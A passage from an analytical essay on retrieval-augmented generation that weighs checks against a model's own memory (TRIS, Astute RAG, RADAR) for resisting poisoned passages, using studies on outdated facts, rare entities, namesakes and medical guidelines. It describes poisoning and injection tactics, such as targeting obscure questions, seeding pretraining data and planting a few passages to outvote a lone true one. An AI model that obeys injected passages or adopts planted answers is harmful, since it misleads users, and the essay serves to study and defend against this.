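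This matters for the break-even rate, which was calculated as if attacked questions were like all the others. Let *h*′ be closed-book accuracy on the attacked questions alone. The strict check gains *h*′ − *R*(1 − *s*) on each attacked question and loses *R* − *h* on each of the rest. With *R* = 0.8, *s* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.72, the loss is 0.08. If *h*′ is also 0.72, the gain is 0.64 and the break-even rate is 11%, as before. If the attacker picks obscure questions on which *h*′ is 0.2, the gain falls to 0.12 and the break-even rate rises to 40%. Attacks on famous facts would instead lower the break-even rate, and a prior check is well suited to stopping them.

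### Unequal harms

Counting every wrong answer equally favors trusting retrieval. An attacker chooses the false answer for a purpose, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, so it may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. If an attacker's answer is *L* times as harmful as an ordinary wrong answer, the strict check pays when

*q* > (*R* − *h*) / [*s*(*L* − 1 + *R*)].

With *L* = 1 this is the original formula. With *L* = 10, the threshold for *h* = 0.4 falls from 56% to about 4.5%, and for *h* = 0.72 from 11% to about 0.9%. These lower thresholds are the best argument for a prior check in a system that handles payments or passwords, even if attacks are rare. But missed corrections can also do harm without an attacker. For example, a system that discards a notice withdrawing a medicine may hurt someone. Counting such errors at their actual harm raises the threshold.

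### Passages that depend on each other

The formulas use averages, but poisoned passages arrive in batches. Suppose an attacker plants five of the ten retrieved passages for 2% of questions and none for the rest. The average *p* is 1%, and for a model with *h* = 0.9, 91% of the deleted passages are still honest. On the attacked questions, only about 9% of the deleted passages are honest, while on the other questions all of them are. An operator who could recognize an attack from some other sign could run the check only where it helps. TRIS follows this reasoning by using the check only when the structural layers disagree.

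Counting sources doesn't reliably supply that sign. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that the Pravda network's sites, about 150 of them, republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. Ten agreeing pages may therefore amount to one source. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes other false stories that spread the same way, through fringe outlets, until AI systems that summarize the web pick them up. A strict check also deletes correct passages as a group, because they all contradict the model's memory when that memory is wrong.

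An attacker may also influence the prior. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and concluded that outsiders could use comments to get false text into training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda material in Common Crawl and signs that models had absorbed some of it. If half of the poisoned passages agreed with the prior, the share of deleted passages that are true would rise from 91% to 95% in the first example. On questions where the poisoned passages agree with the prior, the check would keep them and delete the true passages that contradict them.

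## Facts that changed after training

Checking retrieved text against what the model already knows does harm when the model is confidently wrong. This can happen when a fact changes after the knowledge cutoff, because the model still has the old value and may assert it. If the subject itself is new, such as a film released after the cutoff, the model has no answer and can admit that it doesn't know.

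### New subjects and replaced facts

Dai and colleagues included questions about both new subjects and replaced facts. One question about a new subject asks who wrote the screenplay of *Amelia's Children*, a Portuguese horror film from 2024. For a model whose training data ended in February 2023, before the film existed, they recorded the model's memory as "none". One question about a replaced fact asks for the most recent singles champion of the Monterrey Open, a tennis tournament. The old answer is Leylah Fernandez, who won in 2021, and the new one is Donna Vekić, who won in 2023.

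The earlier formula for benign accuracy with a check that respects abstention, *h* + (1 − *h* − *w*)*R*, shows how much the difference matters. On questions whose answers postdate the model's training, the prior is almost never right, so *h* is close to zero and the formula reduces to

(1 − *w*)*R*,

where *w* is again the share of confident wrong answers. Take *R* = 0.8. If the model makes up an answer to 10% of the questions about new subjects, the system still gets 72% of them right. If it repeats the old answer to 90% of the questions about replaced facts, the system gets 8% right. A test that mixed the two, with four questions about new subjects for every one about a replaced fact, would report an accuracy of 59%. That looks like a moderate loss, although the system would be wrong about nearly every replaced fact.

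The values of *w* here are invented, and real questions don't fall into such clear groups. A model may guess who wrote a film it has never heard of. It may also hedge about the tennis champion, because the tournament is held every year and the model's information is old. Companies don't change leaders on a schedule, so the model has less indication that its answer to the Apple question may be out of date.

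The question set from Dai and colleagues contains 11,326 questions about replaced facts and 9,523 about new subjects, and about half of them come with a doctored passage. It doesn't test how confident a model is in its own outdated memory. To put all models on an equal footing, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write out the old answer as a paragraph and supplied it as the model's knowledge. In the tennis example, that paragraph dates Fernandez's win to March 2021, while the true passage dates Vekić's to 2023. A model that reads both can compare the years, which it couldn't do if it had only recalled a name such as "Tim Cook". The main results also pool replaced facts with new subjects, so they don't show which the methods handled worse.

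### The TRIS test on recent events

Munir and colleagues ran a small test of the TRIS check on ten questions about events that were clearly after the model's cutoff and that the model didn't know about. The check abstained on all ten questions and kept all 50 genuine passages, while the two structural layers removed all 30 planted passages. Munir and colleagues concluded that without a prior, the check stops acting and doesn't falsely reject passages.

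The result supports that conclusion for new subjects, but the 50 passages are weaker evidence than the number suggests. When the model abstains on a question, the system keeps all of that question's passages, so the test is effectively ten trials of whether the model abstains.

The ten questions that Munir and colleagues chose don't cover replaced facts. They are about events the model didn't know about, which leaves out cases where it would have kept an old answer despite the retrieved text. On a question like the one about Apple, whether a true passage was kept would depend on the exception for legitimate updates, which none of the ten questions triggered.

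A test of replaced facts would start by asking the model each question without retrieved text and keeping only those it answers with the outdated fact. It would then need true passages, some that announce the change and others that mention the new fact in passing, because the exception probably protects announcements better. Forged passages in the same two styles would show whether the check can distinguish real updates from invented ones. If the check kept true and forged announcements equally often, the exception would protect true updates only by letting forgeries through as well.

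### Astute RAG on news questions

The largest reported loss on questions about the news comes from Chen and colleagues, who in May 2026 compared their own defense, RADAR, with several others, including Astute RAG. They tested a DeepSeek model on RealTimeQA. With ten retrieved passages and no attack, the undefended system answered 75% of the questions correctly and Astute RAG 35%. With fifty passages, the scores were 75% and 41%. A poisoned passage at the top of the ten results lowered the undefended system's score to 38%, so Astute RAG reduced accuracy about as much as the attack did.

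A year earlier, Dai and colleagues found no loss for Astute RAG on the same benchmark. It scored 74.03% with GPT-3.5-turbo and 75.0% with Qwen 72B, slightly higher than the undefended systems. The table shows how the two tests differed.

| | DeepSeek test (2026) | GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen 72B test (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the questions | Not given | After October 2023 |
| Number of questions | Not given; the scores fit 100 | 468 selected; most scores fit about 80 |
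| Evidence | 10 or 50 retrieved passages | The evidence that goes with each question |
| Scoring | Match with the correct answer | Exact match |
| Undefended accuracy | 75% | 72.5% and 70.25% |
| Astute RAG accuracy | 35% and 41% | 74.03% and 75.0% |

Both samples seem to be small. The RealTimeQA scores from Chen and colleagues are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 questions. Dai and colleagues selected 468 questions, but a score of 74.03% isn't possible on 468, even as an average of three runs. It does match 57 correct answers out of 77. With samples of this size, a score near 75% has a margin of error of eight to ten points, which could easily explain the small gains in the earlier test, but not a loss of 40 points.

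The dates don't fit well with the obvious explanation, outdated memory. The models in the earlier test had cutoffs before February 2023 and were given questions from after October 2023, so they can't have learned the answers in training. If outdated memory were the main cause, those models should have been affected most. Chen and colleagues cite the 2023 paper on RealTimeQA and the December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3. If their questions came from early editions of RealTimeQA, DeepSeek-V3 could have learned many of the answers in training, and its memory would have helped.

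A method that did rely on memory performed poorly on these questions. Dai and colleagues also tested universal self-consistency, which they describe as enforcing consistency with the model's internal knowledge. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it scored 26.25% on RealTimeQA, while a prompt that gives priority to retrieved text scored 76.25%. On HotpotQA questions with poisoned passages, where the model also received correct text as its memory, self-consistency did better, scoring 70.7% against 23.5% for the other prompt. Astute RAG's score of 74.03% on RealTimeQA therefore suggests that it seldom preferred memory there.

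The kind of evidence used in each test may explain why. Each question in the earlier test came with the text that answers it, so a wrong memory would have had little support. Ten search results can include older articles that match the model's memory and outweigh the update, as in the Apple example. Nobody has tested this explanation by running one version of Astute RAG on the same questions with both kinds of evidence.

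Facts that changed after training can't explain all of DeepSeek's losses, because some of them were outside the news. The table gives the scores from Chen and colleagues with ten passages and no attack.

| Task | Undefended | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|
| RealTimeQA (news) | 75.0% | 35.0% |
| Natural Questions | 70.2% | 27.4% |
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 45.2% |
| Writing biographies | 77.2 | 87.8 |

The answers to most questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA were settled years before DeepSeek-V3 was trained, so outdated memory can't explain much of the loss on them. Too much trust in memory isn't a convincing explanation either, because a system that ignored every retrieved passage would still match the model's closed-book accuracy, and a large model from late 2024 could very probably answer more than 45% of trivia questions from memory. Astute RAG seems to have lost correct answers that the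 model had both in memory and in the retrieved passages.

Refusals would produce this result, as would answers in a form the scoring didn't accept. When Chen and colleagues put a poisoned passage at the top of ten RealTimeQA results, Astute RAG gave the correct answer to 21% of the questions and the attacker's answer to 15%. At least 64% of its answers were neither, compared with at least 5% for the undefended system. Some of these could have been outdated answers, but the biography results suggest that scoring played a part. Astute RAG did better than the undefended system when a DeepSeek model graded the biographies for accuracy instead of looking for a short answer. Chen and colleagues don't give their Astute RAG prompt, so refusals and formatting both remain conjecture.

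Results for two other models make outdated memory a more plausible explanation again. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Grok-4-fast on RealTimeQA only under prompt injection, in which one retrieved passage contains an instruction to give the attacker's answer. The undefended systems often followed the instruction, so they are a poor baseline. RADAR is a better one because it selects passages by how well they agree with each other and doesn't consult the model's memory. The table shows accuracy for Astute RAG, then RADAR, when the injected instruction is in the last of ten passages.

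| Model | RealTimeQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 23% / 75% | 22% / 65% | 40% / 70% |
| GPT-4o | 35% / 76% | 43% / 66% | 65% / 69% |
| Grok-4-fast | 18% / 69% | 52% / 62% | 71% / 71% |

With Grok-4-fast, Astute RAG did as well as RADAR on trivia but trailed it by 51 points on the news. With GPT-4o, the gap was 4 points on trivia and 41 on the news. The injected instruction succeeded against Astute RAG on at most 13% of the questions in any of these tests, so it can't have caused most of the gap on the news. A method that trusts the model's memory too much would do well on old trivia and badly on recent events, as Astute RAG did.

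The gap on news questions may have other causes, so I would not attribute it to one alone. Fewer of the retrieved passages may contain the answer, which would make a correct group of passages easier to outvote. The DeepSeek model also scored slightly higher on a separate set of questions whose answers change from year to year, with 73% using Astute RAG and 71% without a defense.

The figures fit two separate faults better. One reduced the number of correct short answers DeepSeek gave on every subject, and the other made all three models less accurate on the news. To separate them, someone would have to read the answers marked wrong and count how many were outdated, how many were refusals and how many were scored incorrectly.

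### When the model has learned both answers

A model can also give an outdated answer about a change that happened before its cutoff. Its training data then contains both the old fact and the new one, and the old one may win. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict. For a question *q* and a cue *c* that supplies a date, they define it by two conditions:

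P(old | *q*) > P(new | *q*) and P(new | *q*, *c*) ≫ P(old | *q*, *c*).

The model assigns a higher probability to the old answer than to the new one when the question has no date, but a clearly higher probability to the new answer when the question includes a date. A further filter removes cases in which the model has barely learned the new answer, by requiring an average probability of roughly 5% or more per token of that answer when the question is dated.

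Hossain and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to collect 8,746 changes of office that took place between 2010 and 2024. These involved heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, head coaches and chairpersons. They tested four small open-weight models without chat training on a plain question, "Who is the [role] of [subject]?", and a dated version that began with "As of" and a date within the new holder's term. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the names of the old and new holders.

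Between 4% and 10% of the changes that passed the filter were conflicts, depending on the model. For heads of state, the share reached 23.5% in one model. The researchers then tried putting a date before the plain question and, separately, telling the model to answer with the current fact.

| Model | Conflicts found | New answer with a date | New answer with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 101 | 61% | 42% |
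| Qwen-2.5-7B | 248 | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 481 | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 596 | 81% | 19% |

Adding the date to the question recovered the new answer in 61% to 81% of the conflicts, far more often than the instruction did. Copying the model's internal state at a single layer from the dated question into its processing of the plain one also switched the answer, in 72% to 85% of cases. Both results indicate that the model already contained the new fact.

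Prior checks usually elicit the model's own answer with a question that gives no date. The model gives the old name even though it has also learned the new one, so the check counts a true passage with the new name as a contradiction. Adding a date to the question is an easy remedy to try. In the experiment, this left 93% to 98% of the answers without a conflict unchanged.

The recovery rates of 61% to 81% are less impressive given how the cases were selected. A change counted as a conflict only if one dated question had already brought out the new answer, so the rates measure how often a second, shorter way of giving the date also worked. Each model preferred the old name for 53% to 54% of all 8,746 changes, or about 4,700. Confirmed conflicts were only about 2% of these for the smallest model and 13% for Llama. In the rest, the model either didn't know the new answer well enough or didn't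 clearly switch to it when given a date.

A working system also lacks information that the researchers had. They chose a date when the new person was known to be in office, whereas a system has only today's date, which may be long after the model's cutoff. They also supplied the two names whose probabilities they compared. When the models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text without a name, and none of the remedies consistently produced the new name. Larger models with chat training might do better, but this experiment didn't include them.

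Adding a date to a question can't recover a fact that the model never learned. If a model's training data ended in January 2026, asking "As of October 2026, who heads Apple?" can at most lead it to answer that it doesn't know. A model whose data ended in late April, after Apple had announced that John Ternus would succeed Tim Cook, might answer Ternus when the question includes the date and Cook when it doesn't.

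Hossain and colleagues had little success detecting which of a model's answers were outdated. They trained a detector on the models' internal states and tested it on people and organizations it hadn't seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.47 and 0.66. A second model might catch some of these errors, since only six changes caused a conflict in all four models. But Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, about 40% of Mistral's total, and two models with similar training cutoffs would both miss a later change.

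### Facts that change often

Evidence from DynamicQA, a question set from 2024, suggests that models are less ready to accept new information about changeable facts than about static ones, which would limit how many of these errors retrieval can correct by itself. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes how her group divided facts into static ones with a single answer, temporal ones that change over time, and disputable ones that depend on the point of view. The group gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned and measured how far the passages shifted the meaning of their answers.

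The passages shifted answers about static facts more than answers about changing or disputed ones. A fact's changeability predicted resistance to the passages more consistently than the popularity of its subject, which earlier systems had used to decide when to rely on retrieval. Augenstein calls the result counterintuitive. A RAG system needs the opposite behavior, because a passage that contradicts a static fact, such as who founded Apple, is almost certainly wrong, while one that contradicts a changeable fact, such as who runs Apple, may well be right.

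The effect of checking retrieved text against the model's memory depends heavily on the kind of fact. A model without this check accepts false text about static facts too easily, and the check could prevent that. But when a fact can change, the model already resists correction, and the check would make it resist more. Some proposed systems therefore classify questions by how fast their answers change before deciding how much to rely on memory.

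Hossain and colleagues' work suggests one possible reason for the resistance. A model may have learned several versions of a changeable fact and settled on one, though neither group has shown that this is the cause. The DynamicQA result is only indirect evidence about true updates, because the passages were manipulated and the study measured how far answers moved, not whether they became correct. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

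Later work by the same group is more encouraging about ordinary retrieval. Augenstein reports that in DRUID, a set of real claims with evidence from the web, memory and evidence conflicted less often than in artificial test sets, and models rejected the evidence less often. Models also made more use of documents published after the claim they were checking.

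## Rare entities

Models also make confident mistakes about facts that haven't changed for decades if few people have written about the subject. Each piece of training text adjusts a model's weights only slightly. The name of a famous film's director is reinforced by thousands of pages in different wordings, but an obscure film's director may appear on only one, and patterns learned from similar films can outweigh its effect. A retriever needs only that one page to find the answer, so retrieval should help most with subjects that are rare in the training data.

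### PopQA

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested this with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They sampled facts from Wikidata that link a subject to an answer through one of 16 relationship types, such as director, occupation or color, and turned each fact into a question with a template. They measured popularity by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, as a proxy for how often people discuss it on the web. They used page views because counting mentions in the training data would have taken a lot of computation, and for some models the data isn't public. The paper cites concurrent work by Kandpal and colleagues, who used counts from training data and found that accuracy was higher when the question's subject and its answer appeared together more often.

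The strongest of the ten models was a version of GPT-3 called davinci-003. Without retrieval, it answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% on the same 4,000, so size made little difference there. Larger models did better mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month.

Mallen and colleagues then gave the models the top-ranked paragraph from Wikipedia. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval outperformed GPT-3 without it. On popular subjects, retrieval helped little and sometimes did harm. The table shows how retrieval changed GPT-3's answers to all the questions.

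| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 34% to 41%. A strict check against what the model already knows would undo both changes and return accuracy to 34%.

Where retrieval corrected an answer, the paragraph contained the right one 88% of the time. Where it spoiled an answer, the paragraph did so only 14% of the time. Most of the harm therefore came from paragraphs that lacked the answer. If a filter could remove exactly those paragraphs and let the model answer from memory instead, accuracy would be

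24% + 0.88 × 17% + 0.86 × 10% ≈ 48%.

Real filters are imperfect, but a system can often judge whether a paragraph is about the right film without knowing who directed it. Checking relevance this way is safer than checking whether the paragraph agrees with what the model remembers.

### The popularity threshold

Mallen and colleagues used these results to build a simple router, Adaptive Retrieval. For a question *Q* of relationship type *r*, it compares the subject's popularity with a threshold *θᵣ*:

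- if pop(*Q*) < *θᵣ*, answer with retrieved text;
- otherwise, answer from memory.

The researchers set each threshold to the value that gave the most correct answers on a development set. The best version, in which GPT-3 wrote a passage before answering from memory, scored 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points more than any method that treated every question alike. Choosing when to retrieve also saved money, because GPT-3 needed retrieval for as few as 40% of the questions with one of the retrievers.

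If the threshold were used as a defense, it would block all planted text about famous subjects and leave text about obscure ones unchecked. It would also fail on the question about Apple's chief executive, because Apple is so popular that the router would skip retrieval and the model would answer Tim Cook. Page views indicate how much a model has probably learned about a subject, but not whether that information is still current. Later routers use other signals as well.

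### Have newer models closed the gap?

Recent models store most rare facts but often fail to produce them when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and had it supply the missing name or date. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). A model passed only if it answered each of the four correctly in most of its attempts.

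One study compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. When it could reason before answering, the recall gap shrank from about 21 points to 12.5.

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had models write freely about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and counted how many of the claims Wikipedia supported. The table compares their results for GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro.

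| Measurement | Popular | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro: stored facts recalled directly | 85% | 63% |
| Gemini-3-Pro: stored facts recalled with reasoning | 96% | 83% |
| GPT-5: supported claims about rivers | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-5: supported claims about disasters | 88% | 63% |
| GPT-5: supported claims about car models | 77% | 63% |

Part of GPT-5's gap comes from the scoring. For the figures in the table, claims were checked only against the subject's own Wikipedia page, and a short page can't confirm every true claim. When Braslavski and colleagues added search results from Wikipedia, the gap for rivers fell from 24 points to 13. On the other hand, both tests leave out subjects without a Wikipedia article, which models probably know even less about.

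To find out what the model already knows, TrustRAG asks it for a statement of under fifty words and TRIS asks it for a direct answer. Calderon and colleagues found that recall of rare facts was weakest in short answers like these, given without reasoning. Letting the model reason first should reduce false rejections, though it makes every check slower and more expensive.

A check leaves a passage alone when the model answers that it doesn't know, so low recall alone doesn't make the check reject true text. *Beyond Questions* (2026) suggests that models differ in whether their statements are less accurate for obscure subjects. It divides 600 Wikidata subjects into three groups by the number of facts recorded about them. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the recorded facts for the most obscure group and 47% for the best-known, but its statements were slightly more accurate for the obscure group (69%,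 against 62%). DeepSeek V3.2's statements were less accurate for the obscure group (37%, against 48%). A check built on DeepSeek would therefore compare retrieved text with more false claims on the subjects where the model recalls least.

### Namesakes and typical answers

Some of these false beliefs are guesses based on the category. Mallen and colleagues found that when a relationship type had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as red for a question about color. Such guesses look like knowledge because they are often right, but they are wrong for unusual subjects, whose pages then contradict the model.

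Other errors come from confusing two things with the same name. Shared names are more common among less popular subjects. Braslavski and colleagues counted eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia in September 2025. Suppose a tourist office in Argentina runs an assistant that searches the web, and a visitor asks which sea the Colorado River flows into. The visitor means the Argentine river, which flows into the Atlantic. The assistant retrieves ten passages, none of them planted by an attacker. One describes the Argentine river, six describe the much more famous American one, and three are irrelevant.

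A check like the one in TRIS could then go wrong as follows:

1. The model answers from memory that the Colorado flows into the Gulf of California. This is correct for the American river.
2. It summarizes the Argentine passage as "The Colorado River flows into the Atlantic", leaving out the country.
3. It compares the two statements and finds a strong contradiction.
4. It looks for evidence of a legitimate update and finds none, because the river hasn't changed course.
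5. It deletes the passage. The six that remain agree with its memory, and the visitor gets a confident wrong answer.

The exception for updates gives some protection to a report about Apple's new chief executive, but none to a fact that was always true and that the model never learned. A better summary in step 2 would have kept the word "Argentina", and the model could then have detected that the passages describe different rivers, but it would still have to determine which one the visitor meant.

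*To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tested models on names with two meanings, such as an animal and a company. Models that could explain both meanings still struggled to apply the right one, and their errors on particular names were related to popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a similar bias in multiple-choice tests, where models chose well-known wrong answers over less-known right ones. If the same bias affects the choice between conflicting passages, the American river has an advantage even before the system counts the passages.

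Asking the model for its second guess wouldn't reliably help. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured where the right answer ranked among possible next words when two small models made confident errors. On TriviaQA, which is mostly about well-known subjects, the median rank was 5 or 6. On PopQA it was 16 for Qwen-8B and 42 for Mistral-7B, and in about a third of Mistral's errors the right answer wasn't in the top hundred.

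Namesakes cause trouble even without a prior check. For *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) wrote 5,000 questions about a property shared by subjects with the same name, each with up to eight different answers. They found that these conflicts significantly lowered the accuracy of retrieval-augmented models, and they recommend telling the user about the conflict instead of silently choosing a side. In the example, if the passage has not been discarded, the assistant can reply that there are several Colorado Rivers and that the Argentine one flows into the Atlantic.

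### Too few documents to compare

Comparing passages with each other avoids relying on the model's faulty memory, but it requires several independent passages about the same subject. Rivers often lack such passages. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues found English Wikipedia pages for fewer than 10% of them. More than half of those pages were stubs, which Wikipedia's editors consider too short and incomplete.

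If an attacker plants passages that agree on a false answer, a simple majority vote gives the true answer only when genuine passages that answer the question outnumber them. An attacker needs nine planted passages to outvote eight genuine ones about a famous river, but only two to outvote a single genuine passage about an obscure river, and one is enough for a tie. The model's memory can't break that tie because it contains nothing about the obscure river.

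Even without an attacker, a system can reject the only correct passage in favor of pages about a different entity with the same name, as in the Argentine example. The clustering layer in TRIS has the same weakness.

Disagreement is also weaker evidence of fraud when the subject is obscure. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which introduces a test of 1,094 questions about rarely mentioned facts, notes that sources may give different accounts of the same fact. Two honest writers may give different lengths for a minor river because they measured from different starting points. A filter that keeps only consistent text could discard one or both accounts.

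### When search doesn't find the answer

The best argument for consulting the model's memory about rare subjects is that search often fails on them. For the first version of the Astute RAG paper, Wang and colleagues checked whether any of the ten Google results for each question contained the correct answer. For 50% of the PopQA questions, none did, compared with 34% for Natural Questions and 18% for TriviaQA. Dai and colleagues cite the first two figures as shares of irrelevant web pages, but they are shares of questions. The figures are approximate, partly because a text match misses answers that are worded unexpectedly. The paper also gives an overall rate of about 20%, which is too low to be consistent with its separate figures.

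When search returns nothing useful, the model can answer only from what it already knows. On PopQA, Astute RAG improved on ordinary retrieval for three of the four models tested.

| Model | Memory only | Ordinary retrieval | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.8% | 36.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.3% | 33.7% | 40.5% |
| Mistral-Large | 24.7% | 36.0% | 42.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 23.0% | 32.6% | 32.6% |

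The scores are consistent with a sample of 178 PopQA questions, so Claude's gain of eight points amounts to 15 questions. The models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better from memory.

Wang and colleagues also examined how search quality affected Claude across their four question sets combined. Ordinary retrieval helped when at least a fifth of the passages contained the answer. When almost none did, Claude did much worse with the passages than without them. Astute RAG was the only retrieval method they tested that did no worse than memory alone in that case, and it kept its advantage when the search results were good.

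Another of their experiments indicates that almost all of the PopQA gain came from having the model's memory as an extra source. With Gemini, removing irrelevant passages from the search results raised accuracy only from 33.7% to 34.3%. Adding the model's own passage before filtering raised it to 40.4%, about the same as the full method. Grouping the passages and comparing their reliability therefore added almost nothing on this set.

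Bad search results make a strict check look less harmful, because retrieval then adds less that the check could lose. With Claude's PopQA scores for *h* and *R*, and *s* = 0.9, retrieval adds only six points, so the break-even attack rate is about 19%.

Memory is therefore useful for rare subjects when the retrieved passages don't address the question. Using it to delete a passage that does address the question is much riskier, because that passage may be the system's only correct source. In the Argentine example, a system that followed this distinction would keep the page about the Atlantic and set aside the six about the wrong river. It would also keep a forged page about the Argentine river, because it couldn't detect the forgery from the model's memory or a second document.

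## Specialist and private knowledge

Many organizations use retrieval to answer from documents that few outsiders have read, such as hospital protocols, contracts and support manuals. The model's memory of these subjects comes mostly from general text, so it may include what most hospitals do but nothing about the hospital using the system. Checking a document against that memory compares a specific case with a general rule, so a correct document can fail the check even if nothing has changed recently.

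A local rule may differ from common practice. Suppose a hospital's laboratory finds that the bacteria that cause most local bladder infections resist the antibiotic national guidelines recommend first, so the hospital's policy names another drug. A general model asked which antibiotic to give first will probably name the national choice, and the hospital's policy will contradict that answer. TRIS's exception for updates may not help, because the national guidelines haven't changed.

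Professional bodies also reverse their own guidelines. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centers, recently did so for thyroid cancer that has invaded nearby tissue and that surgeons can't remove. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network's latest update prioritizes immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment. The update replaces the earlier routine step, a whole-body scan with radioactive iodine. A model that learned the older guideline might still recommend the scan and reject the retrieved page that drops it.

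An organization can also give a familiar term its own meaning. If a company labels its least urgent support requests "priority 1", a page that gives staff a week to answer them contradicts the usual meaning. Brand names cause similar trouble in medicine. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) lists errors by an AI system that reviewed prescriptions in Britain's public health service. The system mistook Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, for clopidogrel in one case, a calcium channel blocker in another and an opioid in a third. A reference page naming the correct ingredient would have contradicted all three answers.

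Without a check against what they already know, recent models usually accept a special meaning that the text supplies. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tested eight models on phrases whose usual meaning didn't fit the context. Context corrected wrong default readings in 81% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

### Revised medical guidance

A model can retain outdated medical advice even when the revision appeared well before its training cutoff. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. One is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. Cochrane called for better studies in a 2011 review, then concluded in a 2019 review that antibiotics may reduce the risk.

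Eight models, all now superseded, gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions when they had no retrieved text. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information) would give the outdated one about 33% of the time. The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated memory, because they often cited reviews that were many years old. Vladika and colleagues could search only one model's training data, where older reviews also appeared more often than recent ones.

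When the current guideline is in the prompt, newer models nearly always notice the change but often fail to incorporate all of it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the revisions and gave a clinically correct answer for 91.6%, but fully incorporated only 77.9%. The small Qwen3-4B did worst on the 73 revisions in which new guidance replaced old, recognizing 94.5% of them and fully incorporating 41.1%.

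Few of these failures come from retaining outdated content, which appeared in only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers across all the revisions. Common errors included omitting a condition or misstating the strength of a recommendation. Leaving a condition out of a guideline's summary could mislead TRIS in the same way as leaving out the country in the Colorado River example.

### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how far a value in a document can differ from a model's memory before the model stops accepting it. Its nearly 1,300 questions covered six domains: drug dosages (from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians), news, Olympic records, and years, names and places from Wikipedia. Each question came with a passage that answered it.

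The researchers then changed the answer in each passage by varying amounts. They multiplied dosages, records and numbers in the news by ten different factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, they had a language model write slight, significant and comical changes. Bob Green, for example, could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

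The table shows how often six models followed the passage when only their memory was right and when only the passage was right. In the remaining cases, they kept their own answer or gave a different one.

| Model | Followed a false passage (memory right) | Followed a true passage (memory wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
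| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier. They kept a wrong answer despite a true passage in only 4% to 7% of cases, so without a check against prior knowledge, their errors came mostly from accepting false passages.

The model adopted altered values less often the further they were from its own answer. For example, the reference page gives the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg, but the model answered 20 mg from memory. It adopted the passage's figure when the passage gave the original 30 mg or an altered 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

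Adoption also fell as the model's confidence rose. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer from memory. For every ten-point rise in that probability, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the domain. But confidence was often misplaced. GPT-4o's dosage answers had an average probability of 82%, but only 58% were right.

### A correct but unusual figure

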